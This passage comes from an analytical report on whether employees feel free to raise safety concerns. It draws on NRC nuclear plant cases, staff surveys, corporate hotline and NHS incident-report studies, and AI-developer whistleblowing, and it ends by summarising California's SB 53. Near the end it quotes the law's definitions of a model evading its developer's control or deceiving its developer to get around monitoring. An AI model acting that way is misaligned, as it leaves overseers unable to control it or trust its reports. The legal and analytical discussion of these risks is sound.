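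Allegations and inspections had already prompted the NRC to begin its own review in late 2015. The NRC announced its conclusions in a chilling effect letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016). The letter does not give the number of allegations, so it does not show whether the annual count was unusual before the review. According to the letter, the allegations and interviews concerned operators' fear of retaliation and undue influence on their work by people outside the control room.

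TVA had similar information. The NRC wrote that managers could have noticed the change from records of the corrective action and employee concerns programs, but that the managers had not fully acknowledged or acted on it. Unlike at Millstone and Davis-Besse, the NRC intervened before it identified any serious safety violation.

The letter gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan. The company had to arrange an assessment by people independent of the operations department, consider whether other departments had the same problem, and explain how it would measure the effect of its remedies. TVA also had to evaluate how well it had carried out a December 2009 NRC order to address problems with the work environment at its nuclear plants.

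The 2009 order had required TVA to review proposed dismissals and other adverse actions before taking them. Reviewers had to consider whether each action was legal and whether, even if legal, it might frighten other employees. FirstEnergy had introduced much the same safeguard at Davis-Besse. The TVA OIG reported that TVA's assessment found the company had not carried out all of its actions under the order effectively. NRC (2017) then told TVA that inspectors had found an apparent violation lasting from November 2014 to August 2016. The safeguard was therefore failing during the period when the work environment in operations became chilled.

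After mediation in June 2017, the NRC and TVA agreed that there had been a significant violation. The NRC did not impose a fine, because TVA accepted a new order with detailed remedies. TVA also agreed to apply these remedies at its other two nuclear plants and its corporate offices.

In August 2020, NRC staff fined TVA $606,942 after investigators found that two former employees had suffered adverse actions for raising concerns about a chilled work environment. NRC (2020) also announced an order barring a senior executive from NRC-licensed work for five years and a violation notice to another manager. The company and the two managers could still contest these staff decisions.

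### How far these cases can be generalised

Davis-Besse shows that a plant can have few allegations and a dangerous, long-standing fault, but it does not show how often this happens. Twenty-seven sites had two or fewer onsite allegations in 2001, and Davis-Besse was the only one of them with a hole in its reactor lid. Nuclear Engineering International reported that no other plant appeared to be heading for similar damage. Some of the other sites may have had different problems that nobody discovered, but most probably did not.

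Lists of troubled plants can also make allegations look more reliable as a warning sign than they are. Lochbaum's list includes Zion in Illinois, where the NRC had received 27 allegations by July 1997, 15 of them about discrimination or harassment. It also includes San Onofre in California, where a significant rise in allegations led to an NRC letter in 2010, and nearly a quarter of the workers interviewed expected retaliation against anyone who went to the agency. Both plants are on the list partly because workers contacted the NRC, so it would miss a plant where everyone kept quiet and nothing broke.

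The warnings at Davis-Besse were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. In 1993 the industry and the NRC considered whether leaks could badly corrode a reactor lid, but thought it unlikely because workers would notice a leak first, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The plant also had other leaks that seemed to explain the acid in the coolers. The task force's notes mention about 7,000 problem reports in connection with an NRC inspection, and the inspectors did not select the ones about boric acid for review.

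FirstEnergy said that its staff had recognised each warning sign but not what the signs meant together, and that it was unclear whether the signs could have led them to the hole in time to prevent significant damage. John Grobe, a senior official in the NRC's regional office, thought that identifying the problem earlier would have prevented damage on that scale. The employee who filed the 1996 report had described the danger at the time, so it was not apparent only in hindsight.

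## Staff surveys as a measure of safety culture

In the earlier example, Company B's employees noticed 100 problems and kept quiet about 70 of them, so a count of reports would miss those 70. Employees who kept quiet can still say in a survey whether they feel free to speak, though a survey cannot uncover a problem that nobody has noticed. Inspectors can also interview these employees, but usually only a few dozen at a time. A survey can go to the whole workforce, and repeating it shows whether the answers are changing.

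However, a survey collects opinions, and staff may think well of a badly run plant. The survey is useful to a regulator only if the answers are related to how the plant performs.

### Survey scores and performance at 63 nuclear sites

In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) looked for that relationship at 63 nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owns the survey data. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, including long-term contractors, received an emailed survey invitation. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site.

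Respondents rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers began with 110 statements, kept 60 and used statistical methods to group them into nine factors:

- management's commitment to safety;
- willingness to raise concerns;
- decision-making;
- supervisors' responsibility for safety;
- questioning attitude;
- communication about safety;
- personal responsibility for safety;
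- the priority of safety over production;
- the quality of training.

They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011. In the table, a negative correlation means sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems. A value of −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none. An asterisk marks a result that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship.

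| Performance measure | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC from people at the site | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cross-cutting cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings about finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
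| Cross-cutting issues the NRC raised formally | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight in the Action Matrix | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Electricity production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations pass the test, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent, but the answers clearly had some connection with performance. The connection was modest, since even the strongest correlation, −0.45, accounts for only about 20% of the variation between sites.

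The evidence that a survey gives early warning is mixed. Seven measures from 2011, the year after the survey, correlated with its results. They included allegations and the level of NRC oversight, neither of which had a significant correlation in 2010. One would expect this if staff noticed a decline before it affected performance. But the correlations with human errors and with total inspection findings weakened. The researchers also did not adjust the 2011 figures for those of 2010, so a site with unhappy staff and poor performance in both years would strengthen the 2011 correlation even if the survey did not predict any change in performance. Morrow and colleagues surveyed each site only once and warn that their results do not establish cause and effect.

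Sites with lower survey scores tended to have more allegations the next year (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation was similar for willingness to raise concerns alone (−0.38) and stronger for questioning attitude (−0.48). Across the industry, a high number of allegations was therefore more often a sign of reluctance to speak up inside the company than of unusual openness, which supports the NRC's practice of looking more closely at sites with high counts. But a correlation of −0.36 accounts for only 13% of the variation, and with 63 sites the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.12 and −0.56. A few plants like Davis-Besse, with few allegations but a poor safety culture, would barely change the correlation.

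Together, the nine factors accounted for 48% of the variation in the next year's allegations. Nine factors can fit 63 sites partly by chance, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 39%. The factors also overlapped heavily, which makes their separate effects hard to interpret. With the other factors held constant, sites where staff said safety took priority over production had *more* allegations.

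The survey also measured willingness to raise concerns less precisely than safety culture as a whole. The researchers wanted each site's average to have a reliability of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall score met that standard. The published statistics imply a reliability of only about 0.5 for willingness to raise concerns, because colleagues at the same site often disagreed. A ranking of sites on this factor would have depended heavily on which employees were in the sample.

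Research in other industries has found similar results. Morrow and colleagues cite reviews that found average correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. Some individual studies found no clear link. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found no statistically significant correlation with accident rates, although so small a sample could easily miss a real one. Neal and Griffin followed work groups for five years and found that employees' safety behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but their opinions of the safety climate did not.

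Nobody has established what score a healthy organisation should reach. The average in the nuclear survey was 5.61 out of 7, and Morrow and colleagues did not propose a pass mark. A regulator can therefore use the scores to compare sites or follow one site over time, but cannot tell from a single score whether a site's safety culture is healthy.

### Fear of reprisal among the NRC's own staff

NRC employees can face the same choice as plant workers when they notice a danger and their managers disagree. A regular survey of federal employees asks whether they can disclose a suspected violation of a law, rule or regulation without fear of reprisal. Lochbaum reports that the share of NRC staff who said they could not rose every year, from 8% in 2010 to 13% in 2015. In a later round, the NRC reported that 77% of its staff agreed that they could, 12% disagreed and 11% did neither. The Department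 of Energy (2024), a comparable employer, recorded somewhat less disagreement among its own staff, at 9%.

Other questions produced much more alarming numbers. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) lists several results from 2015: about 77% of staff said it was safe to speak up at the NRC, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and only 64% believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. Someone describing the NRC in 2015 could therefore report that 13% of staff were afraid or that 36% did not feel safe. The two figures differ partly because the questions were worded differently and partly because the 36% includes people who had no opinion.

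Lochbaum argues that the NRC tolerates more fear among its own staff than it accepts at the plants it regulates. In 2003, 7% of workers at Davis-Besse said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. At Salem and Hope Creek, neighbouring plants in New Jersey, 6% said the same about using the employee concerns program. The comparison is a fair challenge to the agency, but it doesn't show that the NRC intervenes at 6% or 7%, because the agency had other reasons to act at these plants. At Davis-Besse, the survey came after workers had found the hole in the reactor lid.

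NRC staff also have two formal ways to dissent. Someone involved in preparing a document can file a *non-concurrence* while it is still under review, and anyone who disagrees with an established agency position can file a *differing professional opinion*. According to Lochbaum, the share of staff who thought that filing a differing professional opinion would harm their careers was 22% in 2005, 16% in 2009 and 18% in 2012. In both 2009 and 2012, only 15% said they would be willing to use that process. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* puts the share willing to use the two programs at 69%. A change of opinion is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The questions probably differed, so quoting either figure without the exact wording could mislead.

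The NRC also surveyed the people who had used these processes. Of the 2013 respondents who had filed non-concurrences, 75% thought their performance appraisals had suffered and 63% said they had been excluded from work activities. The sample may have been small, since eight respondents would be enough to produce these percentages. Lochbaum worked out that the same year's figures for people who had filed differing professional opinions came from about nine people. In 2016 every respondent in that group, possibly only one person, reported a negative consequence.

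The NRC blacked out the results for differing professional opinions before releasing the study, saying that they could compromise anonymity. Lochbaum, who had obtained an uncensored copy of the page, called the reason bogus because the survey was anonymous and the page named nobody. The NRC had a better case than he allowed, because fewer than a dozen people file differing professional opinions each year, and some make their cases public. When everyone in a group that small gives the same answer, a manager who can guess who responded also knows how they answered.

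#### The decline in 2020

The agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, has commissioned broader staff surveys since 1998. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) covers the seventh round, run by the consulting firm Willis Towers Watson. Of 2,802 employees, 76% took part. Scores fell from 2015 in all 12 categories that the consultants could compare, and nine of the declines were statistically significant. The declines were the largest between any two rounds.

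This does not mean that fear had increased by a similar amount. The agency was shrinking and reorganising, and 64% of respondents chose its budget as one of their main worries. The largest fall, 18 percentage points, was in opinions of how well the NRC recruited, developed and kept staff. Opinions of the processes for differing views were among those that fell least, although fewer than half of the answers in that category were favourable. However, belief that the NRC's culture encouraged people to raise safety and quality concerns had dropped more than most other safety items since 2012. Readers who look beyond a survey's overall score can separate these subjects, which they could not do with a total number of complaints.

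#### The 2026 overhaul of the dissent process

In March 2026 the NRC shortened its two processes for handling staff dissent. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a non-concurrence used to take 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days, which the agency often exceeded, to 11 to 21. Staff now rank each disagreement by safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on it full-time until they finish. In two trials, they took an average of 7.5 business days.

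Congress had told the NRC to let dissent affect its schedules in proportion to the issue's safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended faster answers and ways to settle disagreements without escalating them. King, the agency's executive director, told Nuclear News that reviews would remain as thorough.

Employees may be more willing to dissent if they can expect an answer within weeks, but less willing if they think a quick screening will dismiss their concern. Staff use the dissent processes about ten times a year at most, so a rise or fall of a few cases would be very weak evidence that their willingness had changed. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC for the non-concurrences that staff had filed. Those documents may show what people disagreed about, but they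 cannot show who decided not to file.

Asking all staff the same questions before and after the change would be a better test, but the available survey series has a break just before the change. The Partnership for Public Service's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* page explains that the Partnership's own 2025 survey used similar questions, eligibility rules and weighting, but its results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier federal survey.

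### What staff at AI developers have said

AI developers have no staff surveys comparable to the nuclear ones. The nearest equivalent is a questionnaire from Coventry University and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. Its questions cover concerns that people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels are available. The core questions take about five minutes to answer.

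Employees choose whether to take part, so the respondents are not a random sample. AIWI cannot ask them to prove where they work without undermining their anonymity, so it relies on how it recruited them, questions only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. Its privacy promises may not satisfy a cautious employee, because AIWI says on the survey page both that it collects no metadata and that it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey.

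AIWI plans to publish a report. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI has said it will not compare or rank companies. The results may therefore help explain why people in the industry stay silent, but will not show which developer has the most serious problem.

AIWI's earlier work has similar limits. *AI Companies*, AIWI's call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews with current and former employees and contractors. A large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. It also quotes from an anonymous survey of insiders. One respondent knew little about the procedures and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using an official channel would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider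 said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

AIWI does not give the number of people it interviewed or surveyed, and those who agreed to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be more worried than their colleagues. The accounts are useful for deciding what to ask in a larger survey. They show, for example, that a survey that asks about fear should also ask whether people know how to report, but they cannot establish how common either problem is.

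A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology, but not whether they could raise a concern with their employer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains companies' own answers about whom their policies protect and which concerns they cover. Even if a company's answers are accurate, its staff may distrust the policy. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* is more relevant because it describes a study which found that workplace culture prevents engineers from acting on the ethical risks they recognise.

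Outsiders may also find it hard to recruit a better sample. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about support for internal whistleblowing channels. A developer could survey its own staff much more easily. AIWI recommends anonymous surveys of whether employees know, understand and trust the reporting system, but says no major AI company publishes figures on how well its system works.

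### Getting honest answers

Suppose an AI developer surveys its 1,000 employees. Half respond, and 10% of them say they are afraid to raise concerns. If 30% of those who did not respond are also afraid, the true figure is 20%. Now suppose the company gains its employees' trust and 90% respond the next year, with 30% of the remaining 100 afraid. If the same 200 people are still afraid, the reported figure rises to 19%. Fear appears to have nearly doubled, although only the response rate has changed. Comparing two rounds therefore requires knowing both response rates.

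A single response rate for the whole organisation can hide departments where few people answered. In the 2016 federal survey, 61.8% of NRC staff responded. The NRC's *1st Level Subagency Comparison Report* (2016) lists the rate for each office, and in the Office of Administration only 41.1% responded.

Results by department matter for the same reason. If all 40 people in one department of a 2,000-person company become afraid, the company-wide figure rises by two percentage points. Publishing the department's result would reveal the problem, but employees in small teams may then worry that managers can identify them. The consultants who ran the NRC's 2020 survey did not show separate results for groups of fewer than ten. At an AI developer, that rule could hide the results of a small team that tests models for dangerous abilities. An outside administrator could combine the answers of similar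 small teams, or one team's answers over several rounds, though it would then notice changes later.

Managers' own answers can also make a workplace look healthier than it is. In 2020, senior and middle managers at the NRC gave significantly more favourable answers than the agency average in every category but one, while non-supervisory employees were below average in every category. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem, but managers can still urge staff to answer favourably, and they have more reason to do so if their bonuses depend on the score.

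People also tend to describe their own conduct favourably. In the nuclear industry survey, statements about personal responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with performance. Lochbaum notes that consultants often ask about co-workers instead, because employees are reluctant to admit their own failings even in a confidential survey. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 8% of workers said they had suffered harassment or retaliation for raising concerns, and 15% said they knew a colleague who had.

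In 2015, 20% of NRC staff had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after expressing a differing view. The agency's internal study identified only about five possible reports of reprisal over three years. Some cases probably never led to a report, but the survey figure is not necessarily more accurate, since many people may have heard about the same few well-known cases. Questions about colleagues are a reasonable guide to what staff believe will happen to them, but a poor way to count incidents.

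Employees who own shares in an AI developer have another reason to answer favourably, because bad publicity could reduce their value. They may also fear losing the shares. Longterm Wiki describes a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested equity if they criticised the company. AIWI's decision not to rank companies reduces the incentive to protect an employer's reputation, but it also withholds the comparison a regulator would want. Giving company results to the regulator in confidence would preserve the comparison with less risk to the share price.

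Having outsiders run the survey helps if employees believe that their managers will never see individual answers. The NRC goes further than hiring a consultant, because its Inspector General commissions the survey, not the managers whom staff are judging. The NRC survey also shows how to update a questionnaire while keeping results comparable over time. In 2020 the consultants cut it from 127 questions to 80 and added new ones about organisational change, but kept enough of the old questions to compare 12 categories with 2015. For the same reason, they kept a definition of safety culture that the NRC no longer used.

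## Company hotlines and hospital incident reports

In the nuclear industry survey, sites with lower scores tended to have more allegations made to the regulator. More reports inside an organisation, however, can be a good sign. Companies whose staff used internal hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits, and English hospitals whose staff filed more incident reports tended to have a better safety culture.

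### Two million hotline reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of reporting hotlines. It included the type of problem reported, whether the person stayed anonymous, how often managers opened the report and how the review ended, but not names or the text of the reports.

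Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports. Business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, accounted for 15.7%, misuse of company assets for 11.8% and workplace safety for 8.1%. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although listed companies must have these systems because of an accounting law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Stubben and Welch called a hotline more active if it received more reports, if the reports contained more information and if managers reviewed them more often. Using regression analysis, which compares companies while holding related variables constant, they found that companies with more active hotlines later had fewer lawsuits and fines. This suggests that a high volume of reports means managers hear about problems in time to fix them, rather than that the company has more problems.

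Their summary of the 2018 version on the CLS Blue Sky Blog gives the size of the difference for a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use. If hotline use followed a bell curve, that would be the gap between an average company and one with more use than about five in six others.

| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
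| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A company that would otherwise have had 100 pending lawsuits over three years would therefore have had about 93. These percentages are best treated as provisional, because Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes slightly different one-year figures from the study, 3.8% and 9.1%. In the abstract of the 2020 article, Stubben and Welch report that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and fewer and smaller government fines, but they give no percentages.

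### Why the hotline may not be the cause

Companies with active hotlines also tended to be older and more profitable. Stubben and Welch, quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*, write that companies with rapid growth, weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings were less likely to use their systems actively. A well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, without either causing the other. Regression can adjust for age or profitability, but hardly for whether managers listen to people. The reports came before the lawsuits, but that does not rule out this explanation, because a well-run company usually stays well run for several years.

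If good management leads to both more reports and fewer lawsuits, a regulator can treat a high count as a sign of good management even if the reports themselves don't prevent lawsuits. Whether they do matters once companies respond to the finding. If badly run companies collect more reports to impress the regulator, the count becomes a less reliable sign of good management.

NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits from research that encourages their use. According to Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail*, a blog post by someone NAVEX had paid to write the company's own paper on the study, Welch approached NAVEX, which gave the researchers data but no money. The post calls the result a correlation but still tells compliance officers that more internal reporting is always better. It also lists fewer whistleblower complaints to OSHA among the benefits, although the researchers' own summary reports no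 association with external whistleblowing. The study covers only NAVEX's customers, and other researchers cannot easily check it because the data are proprietary.

In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) concluded that more reports are on balance a good thing and reflect greater trust in management. They mention managers who tried to reduce reports by changing the hotline's phone number, ignoring reports or retaliating. Such companies would have low counts because they discouraged reporting, and they might well end up in court.

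Welch and Stubben also found that reports based on second-hand information were more likely than first-hand reports to help a company avoid lawsuits and fines, apparently because first-hand reports are more often about minor personal complaints, such as a broken thermostat. Reports with little detail were valuable too. Compliance officers told the researchers that people who file them often want to talk to someone before they say more. A simple count of reports doesn't reflect these differences.

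Lawsuits and fines are also much more common than disasters. If one company in 1,000 had a catastrophic accident each year, a sample of 1,000 companies would have about three accidents in three years. A 7% reduction from active hotlines would prevent about a fifth of one accident, which is far too small a difference to detect. The hotline study is therefore evidence about ordinary misconduct and disputes. Its findings may also hold for rare technical failures, but its data could not show that.

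### Incident reports in hospitals

Hospital incident reports resemble nuclear safety concerns more closely than most hotline reports do. Since 2003, a national database has collected reports from staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) of events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined reporting rates at all of England's acute hospitals. Hospitals with higher rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the NHS body that handles negligence claims, but reporting rates had no apparent link to mortality.

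Reporting rates also rose steadily the longer a hospital had been connected to the database. Staff filed about 67,000 reports from 2003 to 2005, and by 2013 they were filing nearly 1.1 million a year. The number grew because people had learned to use the system, not because hospitals had become that much more dangerous.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison after this growth. It covered 148 hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more NHS hospitals. The table shows how various measures correlated with a trust's reports per 100 admissions in 2011. Asterisks again mark statistically significant results.

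| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26* |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23* |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20* |
| Staff reported an incident in the past month | 0.18* |
| Staff say the trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17* |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18* |
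| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 |
| Mortality, adjusted for patients' risk | −0.01 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 |

A trust's reporting rate was more strongly correlated with how it treated people who reported than with how many staff had seen something go wrong, as one would expect if trusts differ more in willingness to report than in the number of incidents. But the evidence is weak, because even the strongest correlation, 0.26, accounts for only 7% of the variation between trusts, and the difference between the correlations for seeing incidents (0.09) and reporting them (0.18) could be due to chance.

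With 148 trusts, the true correlation with mortality could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.15, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Mortality is also a poor measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only weak associations between these mortality figures and the share of deaths that better care could have avoided.

Their detailed results do not support the claim in their abstract that trusts with more reports had significantly fewer negligence claims. A link as strong as the one they found would arise by chance alone between 10% and 49% of the time, depending on the calculation.

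Reports of incidents that had harmed patients showed a different pattern from total reports. Trusts with more negligence claims per bed had more of these reports, and trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer. A regulator might therefore estimate actual harm better by counting only serious incidents. However, Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may also be more careful to report harm when they expect a claim.

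A larger difficulty is that few incidents reach the database. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 review of patients' case notes, which found that staff had reported only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. If a hospital starting at that level persuaded its staff to report 10%, its count would double even if no more patients were harmed. Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

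Studies elsewhere have mixed results. In *Safety culture and adverse event reporting in Ghanaian healthcare facilities*, people who reported more often rated teamwork and supervisors' support for safety somewhat higher (correlations of 0.16 and 0.14), but the correlation for communication about errors was almost zero. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, nurses who had filed the most reports, more than 21, were less likely to rate the safety culture well than those who had filed none. These surveys compare individuals rather than hospitals. A nurse who files dozens of reports may work on a ward where more goes wrong, even if the hospital's total is high because it welcomes reports.

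Reporting rates also vary by type of hospital. In *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, a survey of 603 Japanese hospitals, acute care hospitals had 4.4 reports per bed each year and other hospitals had 2.9. A regulator would learn little about either group by comparing them without allowing for their different patients.

### Concerns that go around the line manager

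NHS staff can also take a concern to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, whose role resembles that of an employee concerns program at a nuclear plant. England has more than 1,300 guardians. They received over 38,000 cases in 2024/25, 18.6% more than the year before, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). In the report's foreword, the health minister Zubir Ahmed took the increase as a sign of the network's "continuing and growing value".

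However, the office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) also reported that confidence in organisations to address concerns was declining in the same year. In an earlier statement on the press release site Pressat, the office had suggested that cases might be rising because staff did not trust other routes or find them effective. *Turning data into intelligence*, an analysis by the Guardian Service, a private company, found fewer guardian cases at organisations with better inspection ratings and where staff thought better of the speaking-up culture.

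A high number of guardian cases may therefore be a warning even though the concerns stay inside the organisation. This seems to conflict with the hotline study, because a hotline also lets people avoid their managers. One possible reason is that Stubben and Welch included how often managers reviewed reports in their measure of hotline use, so it partly captured how attentive the managers were. Another is that hospitals already have a routine way of reporting incidents, so the people who turn to a guardian may be mostly those for whom it has failed.

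Evidence about concerns that employees take outside the company fits the NRC's reading better. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) covers 218 cases from 1989 to 2004, drawn from the press and from complaints to OSHA, in which employees accused their companies of financial wrongdoing. The accused companies were often large, growing and well regarded, but they were also more likely to have cut staff or to have weak governance. In both the press and OSHA cases, the companies went on to have worse operating results and share returns than similar companies.

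The companies that employees accused in the press also had more shareholder lawsuits and corrected their accounts more often. Publicity could have caused some of this, since an accusation in a newspaper may prompt investors to sue. Publicity is a less convincing explanation for the poor results after OSHA complaints, which attracted much less attention. Bowen and colleagues concluded that allegations appear to be an early sign of trouble.

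Governance also affects whom employees tell. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examined lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the US government. Only half of the whistleblowers had told their company first. They were less likely to do so where governance was weak, and those companies were also less likely to investigate internally and more likely to retaliate. This supports the assumption, used when comparing external with internal reports, that people who distrust their company take a larger share of concerns outside. However, the evidence comes only from people who went outside, so it doesn't cover those who stayed silent.

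### Reading the two counts together

England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), has used both interpretations at once. Its *Intelligent Monitoring Report* (2013) on West Hertfordshire Hospitals compared the number of incidents staff had reported with the number expected, and would have treated a large shortfall as a risk. The trust had 227 against an expected 235, too small a gap to count. But the CQC always flagged concerns that staff had brought to it directly and that it had validated, and it rated the trust an "elevated risk" on whistleblowing. Like the NRC, the CQC used these indicators to raise questions, and it based its judgements on inspections.

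The CQC's wider system did not predict inspection results well. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared its risk scores with the results of 103 later inspections. Inspectors found poor performance at 78% of the trusts the CQC had scored as high risk and 81% of those it had scored as low risk. The score combined about 150 indicators with equal weight. At West Hertfordshire, the whistleblowing flag contributed only 2 of a possible 172 points. Any signal from staff concerns could have been lost among the other indicators, so the system's failure doesn't show that those concerns are uninformative. It shows the danger of adding a useful measure to many others without checking which of them predict anything.

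The NRC can be right to worry about many external allegations even if hospitals and companies are right to welcome many internal reports. In the reporting formula, trust in managers should raise the share of problems that staff voice and lower the share of concerns they take outside. High internal counts indicate health only if organisations also differ more in openness than in how many problems they have. That seems likely in hospitals, where staff leave most harmful errors unreported. It is less certain among nuclear plants, which have long had formal systems for logging faults.

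Stubben and Welch found no association between hotline use and complaints to regulators, though companies with active hotlines should have fewer such complaints if trust drives both counts. External complaints may be too rare for a link to be detectable, or hotline use may depend more on how well a company advertises the hotline than on trust.

The two interpretations can also both be wrong at the same plant. Davis-Besse had many internal reports and few allegations, which would both have suggested a healthy plant, but managers were not acting on the reports.

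A test would need internal and external counts for the same organisations over several years, anonymous staff surveys, and an independent estimate of how many problems each organisation had. England has most of these for its hospital trusts: incident reports, guardian cases, concerns brought to the CQC and an annual staff survey. Reviewers could produce the missing estimate by examining a random sample of case notes at each trust, as in the 2007 study. Researchers could then compare each trust with itself over time, which would avoid the lasting differences that complicate comparisons between trusts.

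If both interpretations are correct, a trust whose staff become more afraid should report a smaller share of the errors found in its case notes, while more of its staff take concerns to the CQC. If concerns to the CQC instead rose mainly at trusts where internal reporting and survey scores were also improving, a high number of these concerns would be a sign of openness, and regulators would be wrong to treat it as a warning.

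## What SB 53 requires AI developers to record and report

Researchers could compare incident reports, outside concerns and staff surveys from England's hospital trusts. AI developers publish nothing similar, but California has begun to require some of the data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. From 2027, the state's Attorney General must report every year on the concerns that these employees bring to the state. No one is required to compare the internal reports with the Attorney General's.

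### Which companies, risks and employees the law covers

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 calculations. The total includes later training the developer adds to an existing model. A *large frontier developer* is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

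Outsiders can't easily tell which companies meet this definition, because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used and can qualify because of a model they have never released. In January 2026 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, also described Anthropic as subject to the law. A yearly total of employee reports will be hard to interpret if readers don't know how many companies it covers. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

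The law's central term is *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
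- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

A *critical safety incident* is usually something that has already caused harm. The law lists four kinds:

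- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

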